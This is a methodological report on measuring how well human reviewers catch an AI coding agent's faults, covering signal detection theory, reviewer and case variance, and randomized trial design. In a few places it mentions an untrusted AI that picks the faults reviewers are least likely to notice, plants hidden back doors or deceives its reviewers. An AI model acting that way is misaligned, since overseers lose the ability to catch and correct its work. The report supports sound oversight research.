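# Evaluating human-AI oversight when reviewers differ, tire and learn

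## What is being evaluated, and why the result changes from run to run

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Serious harm is rare, so evaluators often count how many of the AI's mistakes the person catches, but this count varies a lot from run to run.

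Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs largely on its own, and has a developer review every change before it goes live. To test how well this check works, the company plants known faults in 100 changes, mixes them with 100 sound ones, and has her review all 200 over several mornings. Real work would contain far fewer faults. She rejects 80 of the faulty changes. A colleague reviews the same 200 and rejects 60 of the faulty ones. The company then gives the first developer a new, equally difficult set to review at the end of her working days, and she rejects 60 of the faulty changes. The agent and the rules are the same in all three tests. It isn't obvious which figure the company should believe, or whether the two scores of 60 mean the same thing.

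### The team and the planted faults

The company has tested an oversight team, which consists of the reviewer (the person who checks the AI's output or actions and can reject or escalate them), the AI under review, any AI aid the reviewer uses, and the rules for how they work together. Those rules can greatly affect the result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a language model acted as the reviewer, checking drafts against company accounts that it could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, with 25 defective drafts at each level. The paper notes that the experiment has no direct bearing on people. Still, a company that cuts its developers' review time from twenty minutes per change to five has altered its oversight team in much the same way, and should expect a different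 score.

A control protocol is a fixed set of rules for checking and limiting what an untrusted AI does. In some protocols, a person reviews the AI's work, so an evaluation has to cover that person too.

Seeded cases are items with a planted fault, which the evaluator mixes with ordinary items to see whether the reviewer finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) seeded a coding agent's work in this way for 36 programmers. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports a much larger exercise, in which 917 students worked with AI-generated code that sometimes contained injected bugs. Most of these bugs were small local edits that resembled plausible near misses. Evaluators want this resemblance because a reviewer who can spot a planted fault by its oddness isn't really reviewing the work. But the AI's code also had about as many bugs of its own as the researchers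 injected, so ordinary items are not always sound. If a reviewer rejects an unseeded item, someone has to check whether she was right before counting the rejection as a mistake.

### Detection, false alarms and the two things behind them

Here are the first developer's morning sessions in full.

| | She rejects it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty change | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound change | 10 | 90 | 100 |

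Her detection rate, the share of faulty items she catches, is 80%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound items she wrongly rejects or escalates, is 10%. An evaluation needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but make the coding agent useless.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to interpret the two rates together. Psychologists adopted it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts for sound and faulty items form two overlapping bell curves, with faulty items usually giving more evidence. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the middles of the curves, in standard deviations,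 and measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before saying "fault".

Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* works through this formula with a table of counts like the one above. The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 10% becomes −1.28. The developer's morning sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Her criterion, usually calculated as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is 0.22. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to reject.

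The table below adds the false alarms to the puzzle about the two 60s. The bottom row shows one more imaginary run, in which the company pays the first developer a bonus for every fault she finds.

| Sessions | Faulty changes rejected, of 100 | Sound changes rejected, of 100 | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, mornings | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Colleague | 60 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
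| First developer, end of the day | 60 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| First developer, mornings, with bonus | 92 | 24 | 2.11 | −0.35 |

The colleague can tell good code from bad as well as the first developer. He just wants more proof before he rejects anything, and if the company persuades him to reject on weaker evidence, he should reach 80 faults with about 10 false alarms. The tired developer catches only 60 because she has lost much of her ability to tell the two apart, and to get back to 80 she would have to reject about 45 of the 100 sound changes. The bonus hasn't improved her ability at all, although it makes her look like an excellent reviewer. People do move their criterion when the rewards change, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its summary of the theory, so the way an evaluator pays and instructs reviewers can raise or lower the detection rate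 without any change in their ability.

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize decades of research on vigilance, the work of watching for rare events. Experimenters attributed the fall in detection over a session to failing attention, although a growing reluctance to say "yes" would have produced the same fall. False alarms distinguish the two explanations because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the observer becomes more cautious. But many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with, so their rate has little room to fall. An oversight trial has the same problem if its sound items are so clearly sound that nobody would reject them.

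Separating sensitivity from criterion also helps when studying how the AI's output affects the overseer, because lower sensitivity and a shifted criterion would need different remedies. Many AI systems give an account of the steps they took. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, describes two ways an elaborate account could do damage. It could make errors harder to see, which lowers sensitivity, or it could invite doubt about every step, which shifts the criterion and leads the overseer to reject correct work.

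The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide and that every item has a right answer. For a planted bug, the right answer is known. But competent people disagree about whether an AI's output was fair to a job applicant, so for items like that the counts in the table depend on someone's judgment of which answer is right.

### Four sources of variation

Even with both rates in hand, the numbers will differ between runs, and they differ for four separate reasons.

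Reviewers differ in their true detection rates, the rates they would show if the company could test each of them forever. The spread in these rates is the between-reviewer variance. Reviewers can also differ in what they think a fault is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of mental-health AI, and their agreement was poor on every factor. The lowest score was 0.087, for how the AI handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, on a coefficient where 1 is full agreement and anything under 0.40 counts as poor. Much of the disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views about what such an AI should do, so asking the same three people again wouldn't remove it.

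The same reviewer also sometimes judges the same case differently the second time. The best evidence comes from fingerprint examination, an older and more settled profession. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. They were much less likely to repeat a mistake: of 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match, the same examiner did so again in 68, or 30%. A different examiner would have repeated the mistake an estimated 19% of the time, so personal habit explains some of these errors, but not most of them.

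On pairs of fingerprints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. A good part of the apparent difference between two reviewers is therefore inconsistency within each of them. If every reviewer sees every item only once, the evaluator can't tell whether two reviewers who disagree on an item have a lasting difference of judgement or would each have made the opposite decision on another day.

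The result also depends on the cases. Among 389 true matches in the retest, the examiners had at first been unanimous on 257 about whether the evidence was good enough to declare a match, and on only 2 of those did anyone change their decision. The changes were concentrated on the pairs that examiners had disagreed about from the start. Examiners repeated 92% of their match decisions on pairs they had called easy or medium, and 69% on pairs they had called difficult. The software company's detection rate would therefore fall if it seeded slightly subtler faults, even if the staff had not changed, and the company could get a flattering score by seeding easy ones.

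The fourth source is time. Reviewers tire, get bored, pick up tricks, and begin to suspect that some of the items are planted. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a list of four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue weakens self-control and long, monotonous monitoring reduces motivation, so a person can meet all four conditions at the start of a shift and fail two of them by the end. In the fingerprint study, examiners repeated 92.2% of their judgements about whether a print was good enough to identify someone when they looked again within days, and 89.7% when they looked again after months. That small drop is between occasions and doesn't show what happens within a shift.

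No one knows how far the fingerprint percentages apply to people who review AI. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, and the 72 people who returned for the retest had wrongly excluded true matches more often in the first test than those who didn't return (8.8% against 6.4%). The method of showing the same items to several people, and some items to the same person twice, does carry over.

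### An exact repeat, or the same conclusion with new people

An engineer who doubts a software test can rerun it on the same program with the same input, and an ordinary test will give the same result. Results from AI are a little less repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two language models comparing pairs of answers changed about 14% of their verdicts when rerun with nothing altered. But the engineer can still return the model to its exact starting state and run it a thousand times. Nobody can do that with the developer, who has seen the planted bugs and is more wary a week later. Waiting seven months and not telling a human reviewer that the cases are repeats is about as close as anyone gets to a reset, and even that only checks individual decisions without rerunning the study.

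A second trial with new people can still reach the same conclusion. The conclusion must be one that could hold for both groups, for example that teams set up in this way reject at least 70% of seeded faults and no more than 15% of sound work. If the first trial found that teams rejected 80% of the faults, a second that finds 74% confirms the claim, while a result of 55% puts it in doubt, even if both trials followed exactly the same script. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of human-AI systems, covers whether results stay the same over time, whether they agree across different versions of the evaluation, and whether its parts measure the same concept. The first two checks concern conclusions of this sort.

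The claim also holds only for a limited time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, such as whether to do so after each update to the AI or each change of personnel. They contrast such tests with checklists, on which an auditor marks items like the existence of a stop button. Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but an auditor can complete one without learning whether the reviewer would ever press the button.

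### Why there are so few studies of people

All this is a reason to test many people repeatedly, but few researchers do. To find out why, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Their questions covered human research of every kind, from interviews to experiments. Respondents rated how much each listed obstacle had hindered them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. Doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful scored only 1.2. In every discipline, researchers valued human research more than they practised it.

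In the interviews, one researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had fully planned a $300,000 study of human-AI interaction but abandoned it after losing a grant. These figures come from only two people, and the expensive study involved neuroscience, so a trial of code reviewers would probably cost less, but the gap is still very large. Others described fraudulent participants and difficulty recruiting medical specialists. Crowdworkers and students are easier to find, but one interviewee thought they made the findings less relevant, which is a concern if the safeguard depends on professionals. Developers also update models faster than anyone can test each version on people.

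Money and time don't fully explain the resistance to human studies. When asked how to tackle particular AI risks, both technical and sociotechnical researchers preferred human methods to alternatives such as benchmarks, but the technical researchers' preference was weaker by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Some of the scepticism is justified. One interviewee who works on policy called existing trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed". Resistance is probably greater than Bo and colleagues found, because they recruited mainly through one conference, only 7 of their 93 respondents worked in industry, and the people who volunteered for interviews were likely to favour human research already.

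The interviewees also disagreed about the solution. One defended small qualitative studies, saying "you can still learn a lot from 10 people", while another thought simulation might be better for studying effects on large populations.

Oversight teams can deal with variation in reviewers in four ways. The first is to run trials on samples of real reviewers and estimate how much the result would change with a different sample. The second is to study a few reviewers closely, tracking what each one looks at, does and thinks during a review. The third is to replace the person with a simulated reviewer, which may be a language model, a formula or a cognitive model, and use a smaller set of human judgements to correct its estimates. The fourth is to keep testing reviewers at work with seeded cases, and to design the safeguard to allow for weak reviewers.

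## Trials on samples of real reviewers

The case for testing oversight on people starts from the fact that drug trials work even though patients respond differently. Reviewers vary too, so the evaluator should test enough of them to measure how much, then report the average with a margin of error that reflects this variation.

The variation between reviewers also matters in itself, because the software company can't choose which developer will be at the desk when the coding agent makes its worst mistake. In effect, it draws one at random from its staff. A company that knows only the average detection rate can't tell how often it will rely on a weak reviewer. If true detection rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one reviewer in six catches fewer than 55% of the faults.

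### Ten reviewers and forty cases

Suppose 10 developers each review the same 40 faulty changes. The company isn't interested in these 10 people and 40 faults for their own sake. It wants to know what other developers would do with other faults. Statisticians call reviewers and cases random factors, because both are samples from something larger, and they call the design crossed because every reviewer judges every case. The uncertainty in the mean detection rate then has three parts:

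variance of the mean = reviewer variance/N + case variance/M + residual variance/(N × M)

Here N is the number of reviewers, M is the number of cases, and a variance is a standard deviation squared. The residual is what remains in a single judgement after allowing for the reviewer's general skill and the case's general difficulty. It includes a developer's blind spot for a particular bug, and inconsistency, as when the fingerprint examiners changed their minds about prints they had seen before.

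Suppose the true detection rate is 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between reviewers and 20 between cases. A single catch-or-miss judgement has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reviewers account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this and cases for 0.20² = 0.04, which leaves a residual of 0.1475. If 10 reviewers each judge the same 40 cases, the variance of the mean is 0.0225/10 + 0.04/40 + 0.1475/400 = 0.0036, and the standard error is the square root of this, about 6.0 percentage points. A 95% interval around an observed 70% runs from about 58% to 82%.

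An analyst who treated the 400 judgements as independent would get a standard error of only 2.3 points and an interval from about 65% to 75%. Intervals calculated this way would miss the true rate in nearly half of such trials. The 400 judgements carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, because each person made 40 of them and 10 concern each fault.

Adding cases reduces the standard error only up to a point. With 10 reviewers, the first term alone gives a standard error of 4.7 points, so the total can't fall below that however many faulty changes the company writes. The table shows the standard error for other combinations of reviewers and cases.

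| Reviewers | Cases | Judgements in all | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.2 |

Having 20 people judge the same 40 cases would give a standard error of 4.8 points from 800 judgements, which is slightly more precise than 4,000 judgements from 10 people. With only 10 developers, giving each a separate set of 40 faults reduces the standard error from 6.0 to 5.2 points, because the trial then samples 400 faults. But someone has to write all 400, and it becomes harder to tell a weak reviewer from one who drew a difficult set.

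Small samples are even worse for measuring how much reviewers differ. If 10 reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 27. With 40 reviewers, the range is 12 to 19.

Psychologists encountered the problem of sampled cases in experiments that used words. An experimenter who compares people's memory for two lists usually averages over the words for each person, then tests whether the averages differ. This treats the listed words as the only words there are. Herbert Clark criticized the habit in 1973, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, think it explains many results that later failed to replicate. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that tests that ignore one of the two samples can, in extreme cases, produce false positives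 at ten or more times the intended rate. For repeat studies, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* likewise recommends drawing new cases as well as new people, and often more of them. If the software company reruns its trial with new developers but the same 40 bugs, it won't learn whether those bugs were unusually easy.

Radiology has used crossed designs for decades, in what are called multi-reader, multi-case studies. Several radiologists read the same scans, often with and without a new technique. In 1995 Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published what became one of the standard analyses. It takes each radiologist's accuracy with each technique, then compares the averages, allowing for the fact that everyone read the same scans. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends these studies for software that marks suspicious areas on medical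 images, which is about as close as any regulator has come to a tested method for judging a person and a machine together.

In radiology, a hospital's past scans are a fair sample of its future ones because where tumours appear doesn't depend on what radiologists tend to miss. Control protocols, however, are meant for an AI that might be working against its reviewers, and such an AI would pick the faults they are least likely to notice. The case term in the formula assumes that the seeded faults are a random sample of the faults that matter, but no such sample exists against an adversary. The evaluator can still estimate the detection rate for a stated kind of fault, including the worst kind that a red team (people hired to attack the system) can devise, but the margin of error covers only faults of that kind.

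### Comparing two protocols with the same people

Companies usually want to compare two review protocols, for example to learn whether an AI aid helps reviewers or whether five minutes per change works as well as twenty. The evaluator can assign a separate group of reviewers to each protocol or have every reviewer work under both.

Judd and colleagues explain why the paired design, in which each person works under both protocols, is often far more efficient. Differences in general ability cancel out because a strong reviewer raises both averages equally, but differences in how much each person gains from the change of protocol remain. They also give a simple rule for calculating the benefit by dividing the effect size by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between people's scores under the two conditions. At a correlation of 0.75, the effect is twice as large relative to the noise.

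Here is how that affects the running example, assuming that the spreads are the same under both protocols and that, for both reviewers and cases, the true rates under one protocol correlate at 0.8 with those under the other. Each design uses 800 judgements.

| Design | Reviewers | Cases | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers and separate cases | 20 | 80 | 8.5 |
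| Separate reviewers, same cases | 20 | 40 | 7.5 |
| Same reviewers, same cases | 10 | 40 | 4.5 |

To reach a standard error of 4.5 points with separate groups on the same 40 cases, the company would need 64 reviewers. But the advantage of pairing depends on how strongly reviewers' skill under one protocol correlates with their skill under the other. With no correlation, the standard error for the 10 paired reviewers would rise to 7.5 points, the same as for 20 people in separate groups. That could happen if an AI aid suits some developers and distracts others.

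In the last row of the table, every developer reviews the same bug twice, and a developer who remembers the bug isn't really reviewing it the second time. The usual fix is to divide the cases into two halves. Five developers review the first half under the old protocol and the second half under the new one, and the other five do the reverse. Nobody sees a bug twice, the trial needs only 400 judgements, and the standard error is still acceptable at 5.3 points. What developers learn or expect from one protocol can still affect their work under the other, and the standard models leave this effect out.

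Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In ordinary trials, recruiting more people pushes it towards 100%. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments...*, showed that when the cases are also a sample, power levels off at a maximum that depends on the cases and may be low. In the example, if a new protocol catches 5 points more faults, a trial with 40 cases has at most about a 71% chance of detecting the improvement at the conventional threshold, however many reviewers take part. A trial with 160 cases and enough reviewers would almost certainly detect it.

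### A trial that found no benefit

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two randomized trials of simple aids for people judging an AI's answers. They chose questions from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would already know the answers. Each question had two possible answers. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

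For the first trial, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They calculated that this gave them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) in the key test, which was whether people who had consulted the AI would be more accurate than the AI alone. Each participant answered four questions, first unaided and then after questioning OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had got one of the four wrong when asked directly. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They separately chose a random half to be told about a £6 bonus for questioning the AI in a way that would improve another AI's accuracy.

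Consulting the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would occur 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007). Neither the paired arguments nor the bonus significantly affected overall accuracy.

Each participant faced one wrong AI answer, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right one, a detection rate of 38%. The overall accuracy implies that participants did not side with the AI on about 18% of the questions it got right. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the chat, so there was no error left to catch. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several probing questions. Most of the remaining 12 were slips or luck. People who had seen arguments for both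 sides did better when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it comes from an analysis that the team hadn't planned.

The researchers had planned to use models that treated both people and questions as random factors. Some of these models failed to produce usable estimates, probably because each person answered only four questions and each question went to only about four people. Each participant also saw only one wrong AI answer, so the trial couldn't show whether any particular participant was good at catching errors.

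For the second trial, the team hired 106 freelancers who had already done a small version of the task well. Each was given 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and was paid $840 before bonuses, or about $89,000 in total for the group. Everyone saw an answer and argument from GPT-4. Half also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Simulations had suggested a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48.

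The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74% (p = 0.19). Scores within each group varied so little that the standard error of the difference was only about 1 point, so the trial was precise enough to rule out a gain of anything near 8 points on these 48 questions.

The scores were close together because most people ended up near the AI's own 75%. Their standard deviation was 4 points without the list and 6 with it, compared with 12 among ten extra freelancers who did the same research without AI. Those ten averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main trial. Low variance between reviewers isn't necessarily good, because it would be zero if every reviewer accepted whatever the AI produced. Participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after researching online, even when that answer was wrong.

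The trial also shows how a real study can fall short of generalizing to new cases. Recruitment took place in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first, the list seemed to lower scores from 74% to 72% (p = 0.027). After the team changed the pay and instructions, the 39 people in the second wave showed no such difference. The main tests used one average per person, as in the old memory experiments, so they support conclusions about other freelancers answering these same questions. Because both groups answered the same 48 questions, differences in difficulty cancel out, but differences between questions in how much the list helped do not. Those differences were probably large, because experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert to something useful.

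Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind an earlier, more hopeful result from Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension. On the factual questions, longer conversations went with worse results, which casts doubt on the idea that people were spotting the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. People who got the answer right took 4.5 turns on average, and those who got it wrong took 5.6. In a second set of data, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model, which would beat either the person or the model alone without anyone catching an error. That advantage would shrink as models learn what people know.

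This explanation is plausible, but the data don't prove it. People may talk for longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, even though some involve the same people or questions. On reading comprehension, conversation length made no difference, so people may have made a real contribution there.

### Threats that more participants won't fix

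A trial with plenty of reviewers and cases can still answer the wrong question. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do, usually in a randomized trial. Many of these studies test whether AI would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. An oversight trial measures how well people catch an AI's mistakes, but its design problems are much the same.

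The researchers sorted the problems by three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the trial measures what it is meant to, internal validity is whether the difference between groups is caused by the thing being tested, and external validity is whether the result holds elsewhere. The table lists the nine problems, each with an invented example from a trial of code reviewers.

| Problem | Validity at risk | Example in a code-review trial |
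|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the possibilities | Construct | All the seeded faults are small logic errors, and none is a hidden back door |
| The comparison group is hard to define | Construct | Reviewers "without AI" still use an editor that suggests code |
| The right people are hard to recruit | External | Students stand in for senior engineers |
| Skill with AI varies and keeps growing | Internal, external | One group happens to contain more people who use AI every day |
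| The AI changes during the trial | Construct, internal | An update in week three makes the agent's bugs subtler |
| The groups affect each other or break the rules | Internal | A reviewer in the "no AI" group quietly asks a chatbot |
| People know which group they are in | Internal, external | Reviewers relax because they expect the new aid to catch everything |
| Reports leave out essential details | External | Readers can't tell how long the reviewers had per change |
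| Readers stretch the result to other models and times | External | A manager cites last year's trial for this year's agent |

Rule-breaking is a bigger worry in these trials than in medicine. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get hold of the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The practitioners suggested lending out restricted laptops, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an amnesty after the trial so that people can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. All of these make the trial less like ordinary work. A company that wants to know how its developers normally review code, when they talk to each other and use whatever tools they like, has to accept some contamination.

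Recruitment may be easier for oversight studies than for uplift studies. The software company already employs its reviewers, whereas uplift researchers cannot enrol actual bioterrorists and have to use stand-ins. Even a study of lawyers used law students, because lawyers' time was too expensive.

Poor reporting makes it hard to learn from other people's trials. One interviewee complained that AI developers' published summaries often leave out whether participants had a day or a week. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers report uncertainty, how they recruited any human comparison group, and how well human graders agreed. Their standard is for automated tests, though, and gives only preliminary guidance on human studies.

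None of the nine problems is a shortage of reviewers or cases. Paskov and colleagues left out statistical validity, the usual fourth kind, because the practitioners' difficulties were not statistical. But the 16 studies they discussed had a median of only 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were about half a standard deviation or larger.

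### A stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their analysis before collecting data, name a single main outcome, and record which version of the AI they tested. They should analyse participants by the group they were assigned to, even those who didn't follow the rules, because dropping them can make the groups less comparable. Graders should not know which group an outcome came from.

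The most demanding guideline is that new causal claims should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This is because early studies set precedents in a young field, and a false positive could shape decisions for years. Replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. By the 0.005 standard, the apparent harm in Recchia and colleagues' first wave would be only suggestive.

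The new threshold requires about 70% more participants for the same 80% power. When the likely effect is unknown, the guidelines suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people in each of two separate groups. In the running example, effects of that size would be about 5 to 6.5 points of detection. To learn whether a protocol helps novices more than experts, researchers would need about four times as many people. Few organizations have that many reviewers, which is a strong argument for pairing. Some researchers who prefer to study a few reviewers closely doubt that power is the right goal.

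Whether the strict threshold makes sense depends on which mistake would be worse. It suits a claim that a safeguard works, since a company that wrongly believes this may deploy something dangerous, but it suits a warning much less well. If a trial found that reviewers with a new AI aid missed 10 percentage points more of the faults, with p = 0.02, it would be foolish to keep using the aid while waiting for stronger evidence. The guidelines allow for this, because they treat the p-value as a continuous measure of evidence and also call for the size of the effect and its margin of error.

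They also recommend equivalence testing, which is useful for oversight. Suppose the company wants to cut review time from twenty minutes to five. If a small trial found no significant difference, that would be weak evidence that the shorter reviews work as well, because small trials rarely find one. In an equivalence test, the company first decides how large a loss it could accept, say 5 percentage points in the detection rate, and then has to show that the true loss is smaller.

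The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves studies. Its advice on sample size also doesn't cover how many cases each person should judge. A team could follow that advice, recruit 600 reviewers and test them all on the same five bugs. The team would then have a very precise measure of how reviewers do on those five bugs, but would learn little about how they do on others.

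### If the AI changes before the trial ends

A careful trial can take months, and by the end the company may be using a different coding agent. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was still designing a cybersecurity study when they noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, though its name hadn't changed. Another said that peer reviewers had asked for results on other models. That would have meant recruiting a new group of people, because a human trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run".

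Randomization solves part of this problem. If both groups get an update at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it describes a changing system instead of a fixed one. The problem is much worse if one group gets the update earlier or finishes more of its work before the update.

Researchers can also use one fixed version of the AI throughout a trial. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee access to such a version for the length of a study, and a company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the file. But the results may then be about a model that nobody uses any more. Recchia and colleagues' second trial, for example, used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and their paper came out in 2025.

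Another approach is to treat AI versions as one more sample. Suppose the detection rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some make more obvious mistakes than others. A trial with 10 reviewers, 40 cases and one version then has a standard error of about 11.7 points as an estimate for versions in general, nearly twice the 6.0 points it appears to have. Spreading the work over four versions would reduce this to roughly 8 points. But successive versions aren't a random sample. They improve, so the next one may lie outside the range of all the earlier ones.

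For that reason, repeating a small trial makes more sense than waiting for a definitive one. After each major update, the company could have 10 developers each review 20 faulty changes from the old agent and 20 from the new one. If each agent's faults were a fresh set, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.0 points, so the trial would usually detect a collapse but not a small decline. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, the 400 judgements would cost $7,000, although professional programmers would charge more. The company could also give the new agent to a random half of its teams a few weeks early and compare the two halves. One of the practitioners thought researchers were neglecting such staggered releases, which take little extra effort because companies often release products in stages anyway.

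Old results may still be useful if it's clear which way they are likely to be wrong. Many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken. Until a newer AI has been tested, the detection rate from an older one is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate.

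## Close study of a few reviewers

Recchia and colleagues had to read their participants' conversations to learn how people caught the AI's errors, because the detection rate alone didn't show this. Some researchers think studies with human participants should mainly produce this kind of explanation, and that small studies should stop trying to prove an average effect.

### Description over power

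The clearest case for this view is a biosecurity study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI helps beginners carry out a common laboratory procedure. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory took part. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Those with o1 were following its advice, not reviewing its work, but they still had to cope when it was wrong.

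Three of the five people with AI finished the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. If the AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the scores don't measure what either group could have done without that help.

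Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. Their other reason is that nobody currently uses these studies to make a single "go/no-go" decision. Regulators and designers want to know how AI changes what people do, and a detailed record helps them more than a p-value. The paper recommends splitting the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and recording the mistakes in each. It treats observers' notes on how people use the AI as "a co-equal outcome" alongside the numbers.

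The best example comes from the preparatory sessions, in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The observers didn't need a large sample to see that beginners get stuck at this point, and they suggest that developers could hinder malicious users by having models refuse to give instructions for specific equipment. The mistaken instructions seemed to stop when the team switched to o1, although o1's long answers slowed people down.

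The argument from variation is weak. If people differ a lot, five of them are a poor guide to the rest, which is a reason to test more people. The paper partly concedes this, saying that larger studies capture more of what matters. For an attacker who has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, it suggests giving the AI to about 100 people to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

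The argument from purpose is better, though readers may ignore it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the pilot in a table of earlier studies as "underpowered", with a trend favouring the AI group.

### Finding where a check broke down

In process tracing, social scientists follow a single case step by step to find out what produced the outcome. In an oversight study, the case is one fault that one reviewer missed.

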